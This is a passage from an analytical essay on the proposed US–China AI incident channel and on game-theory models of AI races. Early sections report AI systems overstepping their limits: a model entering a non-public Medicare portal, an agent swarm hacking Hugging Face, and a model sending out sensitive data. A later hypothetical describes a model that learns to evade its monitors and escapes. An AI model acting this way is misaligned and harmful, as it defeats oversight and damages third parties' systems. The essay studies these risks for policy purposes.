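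Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

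### Which incidents would qualify

Three recent incidents illustrate why the missing definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

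The original American proposal covered only incidents that could affect national security, which might exclude all three. The September texts cover "incidents" without qualification, which would include all three. Bessent's November wording covers serious incidents involving the sender's own models. In the Kimi case, that would have made Beijing responsible for the warning, although an American company had received the data and might have noticed the problem first.

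Models that anyone can download make responsibility even harder to assign. Bessent complained that Chinese open-source models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and can be "imported anywhere in the world" without guardrails. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might know nothing about it.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even with the channel in place.

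A warning about a runaway model would also be of little use if the channel's staff couldn't judge what it meant or had no authority to act on it. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch.

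This vagueness weakens the claim that the channel will make leaders reckless, since they can hardly rely on a procedure that doesn't exist yet. It has much less effect on the claim that they will use the channel to excuse faster development.

### How a warning line could become an excuse

Suppose an American company finds that a model it is training has learned to evade its monitors. The president's advisers worry that if the model escaped and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing would think the United States had attacked. They might press the company to stop the training, but let it continue if they had an incident channel and believed they could use it to explain an accident in time.

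Some months later, senators propose a law requiring government approval for such models. Officials answer that the United States already manages AI risks responsibly and has a direct line to Beijing for emergencies. A few undecided senators accept this, and the bill fails.

The first part of this worry is risk compensation, in which officials take more risk because they feel better protected. This requires them to believe that the channel would work. The second part is that officials could persuade others that the channel shows they are acting responsibly. This doesn't require anyone to feel safer, so a useless channel could serve the purpose quite well. A new channel might be more persuasive than an old one because it has no record of unanswered calls.

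Politicians can cite a hotline in a speech even if it has a poor record in emergencies, so the failures of the US–China military hotlines are less reassuring here than they first appear.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the political effect would have to be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a disastrous AI accident, binding limits would halve that chance, and legislators have a 30 per cent chance of passing them. The expected risk is then 1.7 per cent a year.

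- If the channel prevents 5 per cent of the expected harm, it does more good than harm unless it cuts the limits' chance of passing from 30 per cent to below about 21 per cent.
- If it prevents only 1 per cent of the harm, it does more harm than good once that chance falls below about 28 per cent.
- If it prevents more than 15 per cent of the harm, it is worth having even if it ends all hope of passing the limits.

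Even a small political side effect is enough to make a nearly useless channel harmful overall. The dispute is therefore about how much protection a warning would give, and whether officials would use the channel to argue against limits on AI development.

### What a warning can prevent

A warning would be most useful when an AI accident looks like an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to the United States and assume the US government was responsible. A quick call with technical details might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

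The American government could make that call only after it learned of the accident. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A similar delay within the United States would make a line to Beijing useless for the first three months.

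A warning would do less if developers lost control of a system and it kept acting after they tried to stop it. The other government could disconnect some networks and look for copies of the model, but the warning wouldn't shut the system down. A warning would also do less if a terrorist group used AI to help make a biological weapon. Both governments could prepare hospitals and share intelligence, but the weapon would already exist.

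The channel offers little protection against these dangers, which Brown reports were among the subjects Bessent discussed with the Chinese. An official who understood this would have no good reason to accept a higher risk of losing control because the channel existed. But someone who overestimated that protection might accept more risk, like the commander in the worked example who trusts a hotline that doesn't work.

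The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, defends the channel on different grounds. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an AI crisis happens. The yearly American–Soviet naval meetings partly support this argument, and suggest that regular dialogue may be more valuable than the incident channel.

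But regular talks could also make the excuse more convincing, because a government with yearly meetings and a hotline has more to show its critics than one with only a hotline. It would help if the talks produced evidence. For example, if the two sides compared how they test models before release, each would find it harder to tell its public that inadequate tests were good enough.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University likes the channel because it doesn't depend on trust. He told Lim and Kok that it reflects "shared vulnerabilities", and that agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help establish the facts early in a crisis. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could be an obstacle.

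Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 more directly addresses the worry that a hotline excuses faster development, because it pairs a hotline with mandatory safeguards. If the two stayed together, nobody could present the hotline as a substitute for the safeguards.

Keeping the hotline and mandatory safeguards together would be difficult, because presidents can agree to a hotline by themselves but the safeguards would probably need an act of Congress. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel before Cantwell published her framework, so supporters of the safeguards can no longer offer a hotline in return for votes. The framework at least shows that a legislator can support both measures, and that a hotline doesn't have to weaken the case for limits.

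### Why patrols are an imperfect comparison

A president can order or cancel a naval patrol, but American AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to train and release a model. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company proceeds despite safety concerns.

According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that the American side meant to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The published agreement doesn't mention laboratories. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research school, thought the mechanism was easily achievable but doubted it would slow the competition. "Companies on both sides will be pressing for an advantage," he told Lim and Kok.

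American companies also compete with each other, and a hotline to Beijing doesn't change that. Their managers may fear lawsuits, angry customers or losing control of their systems. They probably worry much less that an accident could start a crisis with China, which is the main danger the channel reduces. If that worry isn't slowing their work, reducing it won't make them go faster.

Companies do pose a moral hazard in the strict sense, because other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster. No company could pay for a war or a pandemic. The channel does little to change this. Government promises to cover the companies' losses would make the problem worse, but Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI laboratories.

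The two governments also share the danger more equally than they do in the waters near China. A failed American model could damage American networks as easily as Chinese ones, and Chinese open-source models worry Beijing as well. Bessent thinks the Chinese had not realised how powerful those models were. Beijing has tended to accept practical hotlines when its own people are at risk, as on the Indian border and in space. It agreed to this one within a week of the American proposal.

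Beijing wants American patrols to stop, but Lim and Kok report that on AI it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. A binding limit on the most powerful models might suit the leading country better than the one behind it. Beijing may therefore be as glad as Washington to have a channel that comes without such limits.

A Chinese critic could still adapt the seat-belt objection by arguing that the United States wants protection against accidents in the AI race while keeping the chip controls that help it stay ahead. But this critic would be asking the United States to lift the controls, which would probably speed up Chinese development.

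Most of the people asking American companies to slow down are in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown in an essay on 12 September, although he also thought a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. If American officials use the channel as an excuse for faster development, they will therefore be addressing voters and legislators, not the Chinese government. That makes the claim easier to test than the same claim about military hotlines, because politicians and lobbyists usually have to give their reasons for opposing a law, while nobody can count the patrols that Washington would have cancelled without a hotline.

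### What officials have said so far

Trump's main argument against limits is that they would help China, and that argument doesn't depend on having a hotline. Before the channel was agreed, he was already resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would let Chinese companies catch up, as ABC News reported on 20 September. At the summit where he accepted the channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

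Trump's case for speed also fits poorly with the claim that an incident channel would excuse faster development. He treats China as the reason not to slow down, while an official who cites the channel as proof of responsibility has to present Beijing as a partner in managing danger. A politician can make both arguments, but the case for speed has been working well enough without an appeal to the channel.

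Bessent has come closer to the pattern critics would fear. In the October interview where he discussed the notification process, he also said, "We want safe acceleration." International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he criticised AI "alarmism" while supporting safe development and more cooperation with China. Someone who heard all this might conclude that the government had the risks under control and didn't need new laws.

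But Bessent did not argue that the channel made limits unnecessary. When Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." He put the responsibility on the companies, so his argument against regulation relies more on their judgment than on the channel with Beijing. In November he said the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, which suggests he did not think the channel was enough.

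Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seemed to have the opposite worry from the critics, that talks with China might lead to more limits on AI. Stan quotes him as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His statement is good evidence that the administration opposes international control of AI. It is also some evidence against the idea that the administration sees the dialogue simply as a way to escape such control, since he thought the dialogue could lead to it.

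The Shenzhen meeting weakly supports his view of where the talks could lead. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but in November he said that some joint ones were needed. He would have had less reason to move toward them if the channel had relieved the pressure for limits. However, he named no guardrail, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) had noted the week before that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

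The timing makes it hard to credit or blame the channel for any of this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes how the two governments announced it after weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. As with naval agreements that follow a scare, that pressure may have produced both the channel in September and the talk of guardrails in November.

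Company statements would be better evidence, because companies have the most to gain from avoiding binding limits. A lobbyist might tell a Senate committee that mandatory reporting of AI incidents is unnecessary now that Washington has a channel to Beijing. If senators then dropped the requirement and gave that reason, it would be the first clear case of the channel being used as an excuse. The channel could instead lead to a binding rule if Congress decided that the government can't warn Beijing about accidents it hasn't heard of, and required companies to report them.

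## What models of AI races predict

The AI incident channel is too new to have a track record, so the best available predictions come from mathematical models of races to build a dangerous technology. In most of these models, competitors can move faster by taking less care, and a disaster hurts all of them. Researchers have used the models to work out whether competitors take more risks when they learn about each other, or when the technology becomes safer. The channel could change both what competitors know and how safe the technology is. None of the main models includes a hotline, so they apply to one only by analogy.

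### Knowing a rival's capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a team therefore gets the same payoff from a rival's success as from a disaster.

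In the simplest case, there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities lie between 0 and 2. The risk then depends on what the teams know.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.
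- If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and so an average safety level of 2/3. The risk of disaster is 1/3.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, up to a maximum of 1. The risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

Knowing the rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when it knows the gap and 0.75 when it doesn't. If they are 1.8 and 0.6, it chooses full safety when it knows the gap and 0.9 when it doesn't. In this example, knowing the gap increases the overall risk, because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in the others. But with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, more information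 lowers the risk, from 7/9 when each team knows only its own capability to 2/3 when both know everything.

In this model the highest score always wins, so close rivals have a strong reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states choose their safety levels and get the same payoffs as the teams, but the highest score doesn't always win. The less luck matters, the more "decisive" the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting both states see each other's capabilities makes the race safer unless it is highly decisive. In their main example, it makes the race more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

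Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War missile race, which they think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. However, the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, after Washington knew it was ahead, so ignorance can't explain most of the build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a stronger example of the opposite effect, in which information speeds up a race. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the race was close, Washington sped up its neglected satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

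AI may now be the kind of race in which information about capability is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that for at least a decade developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. Luck matters less the more reliably such resources produce progress.

### Making the technology safer

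*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which research makes the technology itself less dangerous. Two states gain knowledge over time, partly by chance, and in each period decide whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and minus the level of enmity, which is below 1, if it loses. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, which gives both a reason to wait.

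In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the leader uses it. If the strongest version has more than about a 20 per cent chance, both states can hold off and, if the laggard catches up, use only the weaker version. If safety research cuts that chance below about 17 per cent, both deploy their strongest versions at once.

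In the model with these settings, cutting the danger of the strongest version from 22 to 16 per cent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. This assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone. Even if further research made the strongest version as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would be about 5 per cent, slightly above the original level.

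Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Their result depends on the states being cautious beforehand. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous technology already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. So sharing safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, although lower enmity never increases the overall risk in the model. Stafford and colleagues suggest researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can make a large difference.

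They also find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if it badly wants to win and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human players. As its title says, falling behind led people to choose unsafe moves. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study in which language models played the game, a safe move advances a player by 1 and costs something, while an unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 but adds to the risk of a setback. A setback hits only a winning player, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

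A newer model seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues on safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when this risk is low, but that when it is high, both can slow to the pace of safety knowledge, which they call pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain.

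For example, suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the disaster risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half of full racing speed, permanent pacing requires a risk of at least 0.5 on the model's scale, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium above 1. If safety advances at 0.8 of racing speed, these thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A risk of 0.45 therefore makes permanent pacing impossible in the first case and rules out constant racing in the second. The thresholds fall because cautious firms can grow faster when safety advances quickly, so they give up less by not racing.

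The two models are more compatible than they seem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety encourages racing. With safety at half speed, cutting the risk from 0.55 to 0.45 would make permanent pacing impossible. The effect of sharing safety methods therefore depends on the kind of method. A test that lets both rivals confirm sooner that a new AI system is safe would help them advance without racing, but a way to limit the damage from an untested system might encourage them to release it.

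### Seeing whether a rival slows down

In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each competitor chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. When competitors can react over time, they can also use information about each other to do both.

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. If safety advances at half the speed of racing, a firm that hides its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. At low risk it fails however short the delay, and at high risk it can survive any delay. The leader also prefers to keep racing if capability is already too far ahead of safety, a condition that matters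 for AI today.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that advance at the same speed and decide only when to stop for good. Disaster again ends both firms' profits, but the risk comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both have stopped. If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both firms may keep going forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news usually helps, but it can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally. Each firm would rather stop second, and faster news gives it less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first.

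Laboratories could go beyond sharing news and follow a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake. When the laboratories race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario, so these figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

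Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. Safety audits alone would not slow them this way. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory under the accord gains as much from going faster as it did before. Comparing safety tests with Beijing would probably leave that incentive unchanged too.

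The United States is unlikely to give China its laboratories' findings while restricting exports of AI chips. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a more limited bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in return. When the prize is large, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

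### What the channel might carry

These models imply that the effect of the AI incident channel would depend on what the two governments used it for.

| What the channel carries | It would tend to slow the race if | It would tend to speed it up if |
|---|---|---|
| News of an accident | both sides decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, and both can still gain by waiting | second place looks worthless, or the news reveals that the rival is close |
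| A rival's capability | the two are far apart, or luck matters a lot | the two are close and a small lead decides the race |
| Evidence that a rival has slowed down | it arrives quickly and the danger is serious enough | the two only partly trust each other, and each waits for the other to stop |
| Safety methods | they let both sides advance safely sooner | they make a dangerous model just safe enough to deploy |

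The two governments have agreed mainly to exchange news of accidents, and the models' predictions differ most on the effect of such news. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms keep earning profits if neither races. Their results suggest that if an accident convinces both sides that the risk of disaster is higher than they thought, they should find it easier to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model the winner takes nearly everything, so waiting is worth little, and greater catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy early even at an expected loss.

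Accident reports would also reveal information about AI's capabilities and safety. If Washington explained that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power company by mistake, Beijing would learn something about what American agents can do. If most reports described accidents that engineers had quickly contained, both governments might conclude that AI was safer than they had feared, which would encourage them to race.

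The channel could also encourage racing because it makes disaster less likely. Its warnings can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a lower risk of disaster favours racing. This is the emboldenment claim applied to AI. But a small reduction in risk matters only if the race is already near a threshold. In the example with safety at half speed and a risk of 0.55, the channel would have to remove more than 9 per cent of the risk before permanent pacing became impossible. Crossing that threshold would be much worse than the result in the model of naval patrols, where the extra operations often offset only part of the safety gain, because two firms that race for ever under a constant risk eventually have a disaster.

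A channel is unlikely to give two governments the full knowledge of each other that the models assume. Information about capability would be hard to send even if both governments wanted to. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they can count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The two governments could read the same test results and disagree about who was ahead. Each would also have reasons to mislead the other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production to make the Americans give up, but they built more missiles instead.

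### How much depends on the assumptions

None of this work is based on observations of real governments, and small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse their results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose the moratorium. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus the winner's advantage if it loses safely.

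In a simplified version of the model, the size of that advantage can decide whether a country races. Suppose two equal countries have both stopped, and one considers racing alone. The winner receives 1, the loser receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Racing would bring a 15 per cent chance of disaster but, if none occurred, would raise the country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. If the advantage is 0.4, stopping is worth 0.80 and racing 0.78, so the country keeps to the moratorium. If the advantage is 0.5, stopping is worth 0.75 and racing about 0.77, so it races.

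A country also has more reason to race if a disaster would mostly harm its rival. Suppose the winner's advantage is again 0.4, but the country that races would still have 0.2 after such a disaster. Racing is then worth 0.81, and the moratorium fails. The United States and China share the danger from AI fairly equally, which makes this case less likely, but either might still believe that its rival would suffer more.

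How much care states take also depends on who can cause the disaster. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner deploys the technology. In a second version, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, and both states take less care because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The second version fits AI better, since American and Chinese companies both already deploy powerful models.

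Making defeat less terrible can either reduce or increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always reduces the danger, because teams have less reason to cut corners on safety. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how devices in AI chips could help enforce agreements between states, assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were treated as less bad than catastrophe, breaking an agreement could become more tempting, because a state that started a race and lost would suffer less.

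Applying any of these models to Washington and Beijing requires knowing how much each government values second place. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he thinks second place is worth very little. If he believes that, news of a serious accident might make him hurry. But his support for joint guardrails in November would make little sense if he thought only winning mattered.
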